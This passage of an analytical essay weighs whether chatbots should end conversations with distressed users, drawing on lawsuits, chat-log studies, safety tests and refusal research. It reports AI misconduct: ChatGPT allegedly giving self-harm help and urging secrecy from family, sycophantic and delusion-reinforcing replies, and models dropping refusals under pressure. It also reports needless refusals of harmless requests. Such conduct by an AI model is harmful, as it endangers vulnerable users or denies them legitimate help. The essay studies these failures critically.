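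The complaint's account of February 2025 is also incomplete. It says OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content, but Ostrovsky describes the list as new and notes that the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm remained. According to the complaint, Adam used ChatGPT more after the revision, but he may also have been growing more distressed and more attached to it, so the timing doesn't show that the new wording caused the increase.

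OpenAI did not respond to Ostrovsky's request for comment. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms. It also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that count is correct, ChatGPT could still have given him dangerous help between those referrals, which is the main accusation.

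The family has asked for a jury trial. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general also announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta.

### Staying in contact and giving harmful help

The complaint describes two kinds of behaviour that are easily confused. One is harmful help. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam technical information about ways to die, offered to draft a suicide note and urged him to hide the signs from his family. If this is true, ChatGPT broke the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, and no one who favours continued contact would defend what it did.

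Other allegations are about ChatGPT continuing to talk with Adam at all. Months earlier, he had written that he felt nothing after his dog and his grandmother died. ChatGPT replied that numbness can be the brain's way of protecting itself, and offered to talk more or to help him think of ways to remember them. A school counsellor might have said much the same. The complaint cites such replies as part of how ChatGPT drew him in, and faults it for never ending the conversation or sending him elsewhere.

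The lawyers can reasonably reply that discussing self-harm led to the harmful help, because ChatGPT could not have given that help if it had refused to discuss the subject at all. But a chatbot that kept talking and consistently refused to give harmful help would also have prevented it, without cutting Adam off. The better policy depends partly on how reliably a chatbot can keep refusing over months of conversation.

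Models have become much better at this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) reported that an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. In Transluce's independent tests, newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and more often helped users connect with other people. Those tests were simulations scored by automated judges, so they can't establish what would happen with a real teenager over several months. Still, they are good evidence that a model can stay in the conversation without giving harmful help.

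OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec also forbids any relationship with a user that undermines their capacity or desire for relationships with other people. OpenAI said this made a longstanding goal more explicit. A chatbot that encouraged Adam to confide in it instead of his family would break this rule even if it never gave him dangerous information.

Psychosis and mania are harder to fit into this approach, because a chatbot that refuses only what is dangerous must be able to separate the dangerous part of an answer from the rest. For someone who believes that newsreaders are speaking to him personally, the danger may be the chatbot's agreement, which can be present in every sentence. Under the October 2025 rules, the model should acknowledge such a person's feelings without endorsing the belief. In Transluce's simulations, rates of reinforcing delusions or mania still ranged from about 2%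 to 36% of conversations across the newest models, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. With the worst of the newer models, a person in this state might be safer if the conversation stopped.

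## The case for letting the chatbot end the conversation

A man who believes that newsreaders are speaking to him personally can stay up all night telling a chatbot about it. Even if the chatbot declines to endorse the belief and suggests that he see a doctor, he can work its replies into the belief, and he isn't sleeping while they talk. People who favour letting the chatbot end the conversation think that at some point, stopping helps him more than another careful reply.

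In *Why AI should be able to “hang up” on you* (MIT Technology Review, October 2025), James O'Donnell argues that an endless supply of fluent, agreeable text can itself feed delusions and deepen crises. Companies prefer to redirect potentially harmful conversations by declining a topic or suggesting help, but users get around this easily. Companies also have little commercial reason to build a feature that reduces the time people spend with their products.

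Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, warns in the article that stopping abruptly can be dangerous once a user depends on the chatbot or has formed an extreme bond with it. Some users have grieved when companies withdrew chatbots they were attached to. The people most harmed by a long conversation may therefore also be the most harmed when it is ended.

### How well redirection holds up

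A chatbot can abandon a limit it has set if the user keeps asking. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of 18 chatbots on adolescent mental health, includes one conversation with two continuations. The chatbot keeps refusing to make a diagnosis if the teenager accepts the refusal, but if the teenager keeps asking, it says by the seventh message that the teenager has depression. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it fits the finding that many chatbots drop a referral once the user says no.

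Redirecting a user who has delusions can also do harm. One research assistant who graded conversations for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noted that GPT-5 had redirected a user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence, apparently because it borrowed the user's vocabulary. According to other notes from the same audit, GPT-5 calmed the user and GPT-4o was much worse.

Another argument for letting a chatbot end a conversation is that a long conversation may give it more chances to make mistakes. Ending the conversation can also be a mistake, but it is a single decision that can't get worse as more messages are exchanged. This is probably the best argument for endings, and it is stronger the less reliable the chatbot is. The Raine family has asked the court to make OpenAI end some conversations about self-harm automatically.

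The commercial argument is weaker. According to MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis*, a lawsuit against OpenAI describes ChatGPT answering 1,460 messages from one manic user in 48 hours. That is about one every two minutes, and any human listener would have had to stop to sleep. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argued that making chatbots less engaging and less validating would conflict with companies' aim to increase profit.

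That is a reason to be suspicious when a company says that continuing is best for the user, as OpenAI did when it told O'Donnell that experts thought continued dialogue might be better than cutting people off. It isn't evidence that the experts are wrong. On a flat subscription, though, every extra message uses computing power that the company pays for, so it gains more from people who keep coming back than from people who rarely log off.

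### What logs of delusional conversations show

A delusional spiral is a long exchange with a chatbot that leaves the user highly confident in an outlandish belief. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026, and they cite at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases. They argue that even someone who weighs evidence perfectly can spiral if the chatbot tends to agree with them. If so, telling users to think more critically won't be enough.

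For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained logs from 19 users who had reported psychological harm, some through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, about four-fifths of them with GPT-4o. After reading samples, the researchers drew up 28 codes for things a message might contain, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient. A Gemini model applied the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, its coding matched that of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

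Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and in 37.5% it told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. More than 70% of its messages showed sycophancy, meaning they flattered or went along with the user (the paper also gives this figure as more than 80%).

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users also expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts, 17% and 33%.

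In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within its next few messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, conversations went on more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same point. Claims of sentience also predicted longer conversations.

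None of this shows that ending the conversations would have helped. The study didn't test ending them, and it has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. A romantic message may lengthen a conversation, or people who are already absorbed may both write romantic messages and stay longer. Cause and effect are also unclear in the OpenAI and MIT studies described in Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down*. Those studies linked heavy ChatGPT use with loneliness and emotional dependence in a minority of users, but lonely people may just use ChatGPT more.

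The logs are also evidence that ending a single conversation would often achieve little. On average, each user had about 250 conversations and sent or received more than 20,000 messages, but half of all the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so the delusions must have carried over from one conversation to the next. Some users did this deliberately. One had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations. Ending a conversation would have delayed that user by a minute or two. A company would probably have to limit the whole account to interrupt a spiral like this.

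A longer break might at least let the user get some sleep, which matters because sleep loss can trigger or worsen mania. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots. Raters found delusions in 55.1% of the reports, loss of sleep in 15.7% and compulsive use in 13.0%. Intensive use appeared in only 22.7%, so although people don't report everything, very long sessions were not an obvious feature of most cases.

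Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), a summary of the log study, notes that chatbots have no way to "tap the brakes" on a spiralling conversation. It lists better testing, detection filters and clear rules for crisis escalation as remedies. Moore and colleagues themselves suggest that crisis responders could review flagged conversations and join them, which would bring in a person without cutting the user off.

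### A filter that cut in after 18 turns

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) contains an example of a badly designed interruption. In the test, a language model played six users in suicidal crisis, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. In one conversation, a simulated middle-aged man described his plans to a Character.AI character set up as his best friend. The character answered warmly, helped him elaborate on them, and never gave him a crisis line. The platform's content filter interrupted only at turn 18 of 20. The conversation resumed at turn 19, and the character went back to discussing the plan in detail.

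The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often filters fail in this way. It is also a weak test of ending conversations, because the filter didn't end the conversation or refer the man to anyone. But it does show that an interruption can come too late and leave the user's situation unchanged.

The full test covered 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Half the simulated users had passive thoughts of suicide and half had an explicit plan. An AI judge counted harmful behaviours in the chatbots' replies, such as validating a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care. The table shows five of the eight chatbot set-ups.

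| Chatbot | Harmful behaviours per conversation, passive thoughts | Harmful behaviours per conversation, explicit plan |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Whether ending a conversation helps the user therefore depends heavily on the product. Based on these numbers, someone planning suicide might well be safer if Replika stopped answering, whereas ending the conversation with GPT-5.5 would cut off replies that were mostly sound.

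The products that would benefit most from ending conversations may be bad at detecting when to do so. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about passive thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those about an explicit plan. Such a company would need a separate system to decide when to end a conversation, and that system would have to act long before turn 18.

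These figures come from simulated users and a single judge, GPT-5.4, which has the same developer as the best performer in the table. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but not the judge's individual ratings. Still, the gap between products is so wide that a stricter check would probably also show it.

### Anthropic's conversation-ending feature

Anthropic has given its chatbot, Claude, the power to end conversations, but for a different purpose. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (15 August 2025) announced the feature for those two models in Anthropic's consumer apps. Claude decides when to use it, and may do so in two situations.

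Claude can end a chat in two cases. The first is as a last resort, when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests, several attempts at redirection have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. The second is when the user explicitly asks Claude to end the chat. In Anthropic's example of this, Claude explains that the closure is permanent and waits for the user to confirm.

After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it. They can still start a new chat at once, return to their other conversations, give feedback, or edit and retry an earlier message, which creates a new branch of the ended conversation. Anthropic kept this last option so that people would not lose long conversations that mattered to them.

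Claude's ability to end conversations came out of research on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model avoided harmful tasks, showed apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and it presents the feature as a precaution with little downside.

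Anthropic directs Claude not to end a conversation when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) reports that the instructions attached to the tool were broader. They ruled out ending a conversation in cases of potential self-harm, suicide, violent harm or mental health crisis, and required Claude to give an explicit warning before ending any other conversation. Under either wording, Claude should not end the conversation with the student who wants a goodbye letter. Nor should it end the conversation with the man who hears messages from newsreaders, unless he becomes abusive, and the broader wording would probably rule that out even then.

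Anthropic's feature is not a precedent for O'Donnell's proposal, because it exists mainly for the chatbot's sake and excludes most of the people O'Donnell had in mind.

Anthropic called the feature an ongoing experiment, and the evidence that it later changed is indirect. In November 2025 the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded a new passage in Claude's standing instructions that lets it insist on kindness and dignity when someone is needlessly rude. This gives Claude a way to respond to insults without ending the conversation. In April 2026, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison asked Claude to list its tools, and it named none for ending a conversation. A model's own list is only weak evidence that Anthropic removed the feature.

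### Limits that apply to everyone in a group

A company can also limit contact without judging a user's state of mind. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day, and later to less. Break reminders, which ChatGPT began showing during long sessions in August 2025, are much milder. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they are talking to a machine.

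Such rules do well on neutrality, one of the criteria of procedural justice. A teenager who loses access along with every other teenager has less reason to think it happened because of something she said. The company can also give her notice, as Character.AI did, so that she has time to find somebody else to talk to.

But the rules don't distinguish users who are at risk from those who aren't. An age limit removes a 16-year-old who was using the app harmlessly and does nothing for adults. Four of the users in Moore and colleagues' study gave their ages, and all four were between 30 and 55. A daily time limit would interrupt the man who hasn't slept, but it might also cut off the student at two in the morning. A break reminder wouldn't cut her off, because she can ignore it, but the man can ignore it too.

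### What a rule for ending must decide

A company that wanted its chatbot to end conversations for the user's sake would have to settle at least five things.

1. What triggers an ending. Early instructions for Microsoft's Bing chatbot told it to stop whenever it was in confrontation, stress or tension with the user, and people complained that it left too often. Distress would set off a trigger like that. Pistilli suggested looking for delusional themes, or for signs that the chatbot is encouraging someone to shun the people in their life. The second idea puts the fault in the right place, but a company that can detect such a reply could also block it and keep the conversation open.
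2. What warning the user gets. A warning gives them a chance to change course or to explain that the chatbot has misunderstood. It also leaves room for a crisis line number and a suggestion of whom to ring.
3. How long the block lasts. Auren and Seren, companion apps built on Claude, let the chatbot choose how long to block a user from all conversations. Permanent blocks tend to follow only abuse or serious breaches of the terms. A night might be enough for someone who needs sleep, though nobody appears to have tested this.
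4. How the user gets back in. Claude's users can open a new chat immediately, which softens a mistaken ending but would barely slow a delusional spiral. Ensign and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could instead leave the conversation open and not reply until the user calms down or changes the subject. That may suit an abusive user. A frightened one could easily take the silence as abandonment.
5. How many mistaken endings are acceptable. This may be the hardest of the five.

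Ensign and colleagues' experiments suggest some of the mistakes to expect. They gave three openly available models a way to leave, then had them continue real conversations between people and chatbots. After correcting for known sources of error, they estimated that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations, depending on the model and on how the exit was offered. Some departures followed messages in capital letters, discussions of writer's block or concerns about mental health. One model, Qwen, wrote that it was leaving because it had difficulty handling such an emotional topic. These were small models that decided when to leave without any rule about protecting the user, but a careless exit option could drive away the people it should help.

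Even a better detector would raise many false alarms, because these crises are rare. OpenAI estimates that possible psychosis or mania is about half as common among users as suicidal planning, so a detector as accurate as the hypothetical one for suicidal planning would have an even higher share of false alarms. A company that ended every flagged conversation would wrongly cut off about 16 people for each one it meant to stop. That error rate is hard to defend for a week's block on someone who has nobody else to talk to, though it might be tolerable for a reminder to take a break.

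## Do refusals and endings harm distressed people?

The more a mistaken refusal or ending hurts someone, the fewer of them a company can accept. If a curt "no" only annoys people for a minute, a short referral does little harm and a company can accept many false alarms. The case for staying in the conversation is much stronger if the "no" leaves people ashamed or less willing to ask again.

Some writers already assume that refusals and endings do harm. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and argues that a sudden scripted disclaimer can isolate someone in severe distress, and so increase the physical danger the refusal was meant to reduce. *DIAL* (2025) lists "premature wrap-up" among the chatbot failures that distress users, such as ending a session just after the user has shared something painful. Both descriptions are plausible, but neither shows how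 often the harm happens or how long it lasts.

### What users and clinicians say about refusals

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people in the United States in August 2025: 32 who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, from psychiatrists to peer counsellors. They interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

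Participants in the survey read scenarios in which a chatbot refused someone, and rated the psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07. Both groups together rated the short-term effect, over the first minutes or hours, as slightly harmful on average (3.49), and the long-term effect, over days, weeks or months, as about neutral (4.07).

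These ratings are guesses about someone else, and nobody followed refused users for weeks to see whether the early harm faded. The gap between users and professionals could easily be due to chance, since it is less than half a point and ratings within each group typically varied by almost two points.

The interviews give a harsher picture. Tang and colleagues divide the experience of a refusal into five phases: what the user expects beforehand, the refusal and what triggers it, its wording, any referral, and the aftermath. Expectations mattered a great deal. One man had read about people befriending chatbots, and everyone he knew told him about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. He came to think of it as a friend, so when it declined to discuss something, he was furious and felt he was losing a friend. Another man, who wanted help during an online quarrel, felt "kind of betrayed"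 when the chatbot refused, even though he knew he was dealing with a machine and its safety rules.

Some of the refusals were misunderstandings. A man over 65 mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot answered that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He found this infantilising because he already knew he could call a doctor. A woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when it told her that it couldn't break curses for her. Neither had asked for anything dangerous, so the refusals offended them without making anyone safer.

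A third user had begun confiding in ChatGPT after a parent died in an accident. She said that her first refusals made her feel ashamed, as though she had brought up something inappropriate, but she still preferred hard refusals to soft ones because she could recognise them. Soft refusals hid stock phrases in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation, and after a while she found it hard to tell when the chatbot was really answering her. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers. Her objection may also apply to some safe completions, because Tang and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it redirects the user instead of meeting the request as the user expected.

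How people reacted to referrals depended on what help they could reach. The same woman worried that calling 988 could bring the police to her door. She has a disability, and was upset when a refusal included a suggestion to take a walk outside. The man who had been furious with ChatGPT later decided that it had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened without getting angry. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, and considered himself lucky. The man who had felt betrayed also came to accept being refused, but was left feeling that nobody could help him. The spiritual seeker switched to Gemini.

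Professionals saw the same dangers. One said that a hopeless person would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another said that giving only a crisis number could feel as though the chatbot were hanging up. The second professional also understood why a chatbot refused to tell someone where to find methamphetamine, but she would have asked what the person hoped to get from it, since a landlord might have offered to overlook the rent in exchange for the drug.

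Most of the professionals still supported referral because they thought a chatbot's own attempts at crisis support were too unpredictable. They also pointed out that when a therapist has to report a client's suicidal intent, the client may feel betrayed and vow never to say anything again, but the two can rebuild trust over later sessions. A chatbot that has just refused someone usually doesn't try to rebuild trust.

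Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced such a refusal themselves. The survey scenarios also lean negative, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. They searched Reddit and news reports, got 2,791 results, and kept the 18 that described a relevant refusal, and few people post about a refusal that went well. Participants volunteered, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. The study is good evidence that refusals can hurt people and of how they do so, but it can't show how often this happens or what would have happened if the chatbot had complied.

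### A model that rarely invited people to go on

A chatbot can also withdraw from a conversation without refusing. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues tested this in OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that performs about as well as GPT-4o mini on academic tests.

Forty-three therapists and trainees played five fictional clients. Each client had seven statements, each disclosing one known risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness, a past stay in a psychiatric hospital or a diagnosis of depression. The participants put each statement into their own words, sent it, and marked whether the reply did five things: name the risk, express empathy, encourage the person to reach out, give a specific service, and invite them to continue talking. They marked 829 replies.

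Only 14% of the replies invited the client to continue, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. The model was 16% as likely to offer one in its seventh reply as in its first. If the client disclosed past self-injury, for example, the estimated chance fell from about 5% to 0.8%.

The model's replies still nearly always expressed empathy, and they became more likely to name the risk as the disclosures added up. 41% of the replies named a specific service. A client would have received sympathy and some advice, but hardly ever a question that invited another message. Judd and colleagues think that a person who has turned to a chatbot because they fear being judged could take this as a sign of stigma.

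The disclosures may not have caused the withdrawal. Every message added both a turn and a new risk factor, and there was no comparison conversation on a harmless subject, so the model might have stopped inviting people to continue because the conversation was getting long. The therapists also had instructions not to adjust their messages to the model's replies, and a model may well stop making invitations that go unanswered. Nobody in the test was in distress, so it doesn't show how a missing invitation would affect someone who was.

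Tests of one open model can show that the problem exists and is measurable. The Allen Institute publishes the model's training data and code, so other researchers can also look for the cause. But they can't infer from this model how often ChatGPT or Claude does the same, since the newer chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested differed sharply in how often they offered to continue.

### Exclusion by a computer

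Social psychologists have run experiments that can establish the causal effects of being left out. Most use Cyberball, an online game in which the participant throws a ball back and forth with two other players controlled by the software. For some participants, these players stop passing them the ball after the first few throws. After the game, all participants rate their feelings of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence.

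*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants and found a large average difference between excluded and included players, more than 1.4 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical excluded player feels worse than about nine in ten included players.

Whether the other players are human doesn't seem to matter much. In *How low can you go?* (Zadro, Williams and Richardson, 2004), being left out hurt participants who believed they were playing against a computer about as much as those who believed they were playing against people. In a second study, participants who were told that the other players, human or computer, were only following a script still felt about as bad. Knowing that a chatbot is software may therefore not protect a user from feeling snubbed by it, as in the case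 of the man who felt betrayed.

Exclusion doesn't always cause distress, however. Williams (2007), in *Ostracism*, describes an experiment that removed the human features from a similar game and didn't ask players to picture the scene. Exclusion then distressed only players who imagined that something had chosen to leave them out. A chatbot with a name and a friendly manner is much more humanlike than a figure throwing a ball, so its refusals probably do cause distress. A company might soften an ending by delivering it in a plain system notice instead of the companion's voice. But this could backfire, since some of Tang and colleagues' users disliked refusals for sounding impersonal and corporate.

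Of the possible endings, Cyberball most resembles the one Ensign and colleagues suggest, in which a chatbot stops replying until the user calms down. The excluded player stays in the game, gets no explanation, and watches the others carry on. An experiment with text messages is even more similar. According to PsyPost, participants sat alone in a room and sent messages, and some got no reply for eight minutes. Those who got no reply reported less belonging, control, self-esteem and meaning than those who got answers. These experiments are better evidence against silence than against an ending that the chatbot announces and explains.

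Researchers took most of the measurements within minutes of the exclusion, but some of the effect can last longer. In an experiment reported in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, excluded players still described a worse experience several hours after leaving the laboratory, even though the researchers had told them the truth about the game. Researchers can't ethically exclude people for months to measure the longer-term effects.

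The participants also weren't in crisis. Williams reports that the immediate hurt is much the same whatever a person's self-esteem, loneliness or social anxiety, but people cope with it differently. Those who have learned to expect rejection tend to react with more hostility. In one experiment, women who expected rejection judged an internet chat partner harshly after the partner abruptly lost interest in talking to them. A vulnerable user might feel the same hurt as anyone else from a refusal but recover less easily.

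### When a companion changes or disappears

Twice in recent years, a company has taken something away from many attached users at once. The first case was Replika, a companion app whose users often treat their chatbot as a romantic partner. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority intervened, Replika removed sexual role play everywhere without warning its users. When they made advances, the chatbot replied "let's change the subject". Deeply attached users met this soft refusal repeatedly, without knowing why the chatbot had changed or whether it would change back.

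De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. Posts containing phrases linked to mental health problems rose from 4 before the update (0.13% of posts) to 63 after it (0.65%). Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March, Replika let its earlier users restore their old companions.

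The surge of negative posts wasn't seasonal, since nothing similar happened in early 2022, and no similar surge followed another Replika update that June. The evidence on mental health is weaker. Upset users post more, and the phrases counted as signs of mental health problems included "I feel alone", which isn't a sign of illness. When De Freitas and colleagues read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health problems, 34 mentioned such struggles and 32 blamed them on changes to the person's Replika. These people may have been right, but the researchers acknowledge that counts of posts can't prove it.

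They therefore ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps each imagined an update to their companion. In some versions the companion stayed the same, and in others it was cold, lost interest in deep conversation, and rejected attempts to spend time together. Some people also read that they could go back to the original. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, on a scale up to 100.

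| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the original |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to the versions, so the imagined coldness did cause the higher scores. The option to restore the companion reduced the expected grief, but far from all of it went away. However, the scores are predictions about an imaginary event, and real users might get over it sooner or take it harder.

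The second case was GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed for most ChatGPT users in August 2025 when it made GPT-5 the default. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from the protest that followed. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

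Many protesters objected to how OpenAI had removed GPT-4o. Paying customers complained that the company had given them no notice and no choice, and Lai found that posts describing the removal as coercive were more likely to talk about users' rights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which sorted about 57,000 posts from the movement, also found arguments about notice periods and how quickly models were retired, alongside accounts of lost relationships. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an option. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the model from developers in February 2026, and no known published study had measured the claims behind the protest.

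The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English on X over nine days. People write such posts for an audience, and may exaggerate their feelings to get a company to reverse a decision. The posts are evidence that some users grieved, but they can't show how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users did, or whether any suffered lasting harm.

### How a closed conversation differs from a lost companion

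These cases involved much bigger losses than the end of a single conversation, though people sometimes cite them as proof that ending a conversation is dangerous. The companion changed in every conversation, and users didn't know whether they would ever get the old one back. When Claude ends a conversation, the user can immediately open a new one with the same chatbot.

Lai describes a study of how users reacted when the companion app Soulmate shut down. Some thought their companion's personality could be moved and tried to recreate it on another service. Others felt it was bound to the app and grieved as if someone had died. Most people whose chatbot ends a single conversation are probably closer to the first group, and may feel little more than irritation.

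However, a user who has spent months in one conversation may believe that the personality she knows exists only there. Being told to start a new conversation could feel to her much as the Replika change felt to Replika's users. Blocking a user's whole account would be a bigger loss than closing one conversation, because the user could not return to the chatbot until the block expired.

Ending a conversation could also do harm without causing grief. If a chatbot closed the conversation with the student who wanted a goodbye letter, she might feel no loss but still give up on telling anyone. The exclusion experiments and the forum posts don't measure this, because they record how people felt and not whether they went on to get help.

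### A trial that could measure the harm

Evidence on whether refusals and endings cause harm to distressed people is therefore limited. Being ignored by a computer makes ordinary people feel worse for minutes, and possibly hours. Imagining that their companion chatbot has turned cold makes users expect to mourn. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned distressed people to different refusals or endings and then measured their distress and whether they sought help.

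Such a trial is feasible, since researchers have already carried out its two parts in separate studies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six kinds of reply, ranging from an ordinary farewell to a plea not to leave. They then rated how the reply made them feel. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial that aimed to recruit 220 people who had been through a breakup, gave some of them a session with a chatbot, and measured their distress seven days later.

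A first trial could recruit adults who already use chatbots for emotional support and are upset about something, but who are not suicidal. Each would talk to a chatbot about the problem and then, following the researchers' instructions, ask it for a diagnosis. The chatbot would answer in one of five ways, chosen at random:

- a hard refusal
- a short refusal with a referral
- a safe completion, which declines to diagnose but helps with the rest
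- an ending, with a warning, a reason and a referral
- a cautious answer to the question, with no refusal, for comparison

Without the last group, the researchers couldn't tell the effect of a refusal from the effect of spending 20 minutes thinking about a painful subject.

Participants would rate their distress before the conversation, right after it, the next day and a week later. The researchers would also ask whether they had contacted a friend, a doctor or a crisis line, or taken the problem to another chatbot. With consent, a code in the referral would let a helpline confirm that someone had called. The researchers would need contact details from the start, because they can't survey people in a conversation that has ended, and the people the reply hurt most may be the least inclined to respond. They should also record how attached each person was to chatbots beforehand, as attached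 users may react quite differently.

Measuring the effect on help-seeking would require a large trial. Suppose that 10% of people seek help after one kind of reply and 15% after another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group, or about 3,400 in all. A university might struggle to recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users wouldn't, and companies already change these replies regularly.

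People who are suicidal would need a separate trial with stricter limits. It would be wrong to give any of them a bare "I can't help with that" as an experiment, especially as explaining the experiment afterwards may not undo the hurt. But clinicians disagree about which of several careful replies is best, so researchers could ethically compare those, with a trained counsellor following each conversation and ready to step in.

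A refusal might also upset someone and still lead them to seek help. The man who was furious when ChatGPT told him to get help might have rated the refusal as harmful that evening and helpful a week later. If a trial combined distress and help-seeking in a single score, researchers could miss that an upsetting reply had got someone to a crisis centre.

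## Does giving reasons make a no easier to accept?

When the student asked why the chatbot wouldn't help with her goodbye letter, it repeated the same sentence. A one-line explanation would have cost the company almost nothing, and procedural justice research suggests it would also have made the refusal seem fairer. Most of the relevant evidence comes from content moderation, where social media companies decide which posts may stay up. As with chatbots, a company turns down millions of people, and software often makes or delivers the decision.

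### Reddit users whose posts disappeared

On Reddit, volunteer moderators set rules for each community, called a subreddit, and remove posts that break them. Reddit doesn't automatically tell users that their post was removed, and moderators decide whether to explain. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) sampled new posts at random for a week, waited at least three hours, and sent a survey to the users whose sampled posts moderators had removed.

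Of the 907 respondents, about 60% thought the removal was unfair and 24% thought it was fair. About 42% hadn't noticed it until the survey invitation arrived. When asked to describe their reaction, people most often said they didn't know what they had done wrong.

About 40% of the people whose posts were removed had received an explanation. They rated the removal as fairer than those who hadn't received one (a coefficient of 0.38, where zero means no link) and were slightly more likely to say they would post in the community again (0.09). An explanation seemed fairer if it told people something they didn't already know (0.20). Whether they thought a person or a bot had written it made no detectable difference.

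Pointing people to the rules may not be enough to make a refusal easier to accept. According to the study's abstract, people who read a community's rules were more likely to see the removal as fair, but the regression results show the opposite (−0.31). That makes sense, because someone who read the rules and tried to follow them has more reason to feel wronged. People rated removals as fairer when they found the rules clear (0.17). A chatbot that answers "this violates our usage policies" might therefore annoy users who thought they were complying.

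In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analyzed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who got an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having later posts removed. Those odds were no lower when the explanation came from a human moderator than when it came from a bot.

Neither study can establish that the explanations caused the difference. Moderators may explain more often when a rule is clear or the author seems sincere, and those authors might have accepted the decision without an explanation. Only 8.2% of the people invited answered the survey, and most respondents were men aged about 25 or younger.

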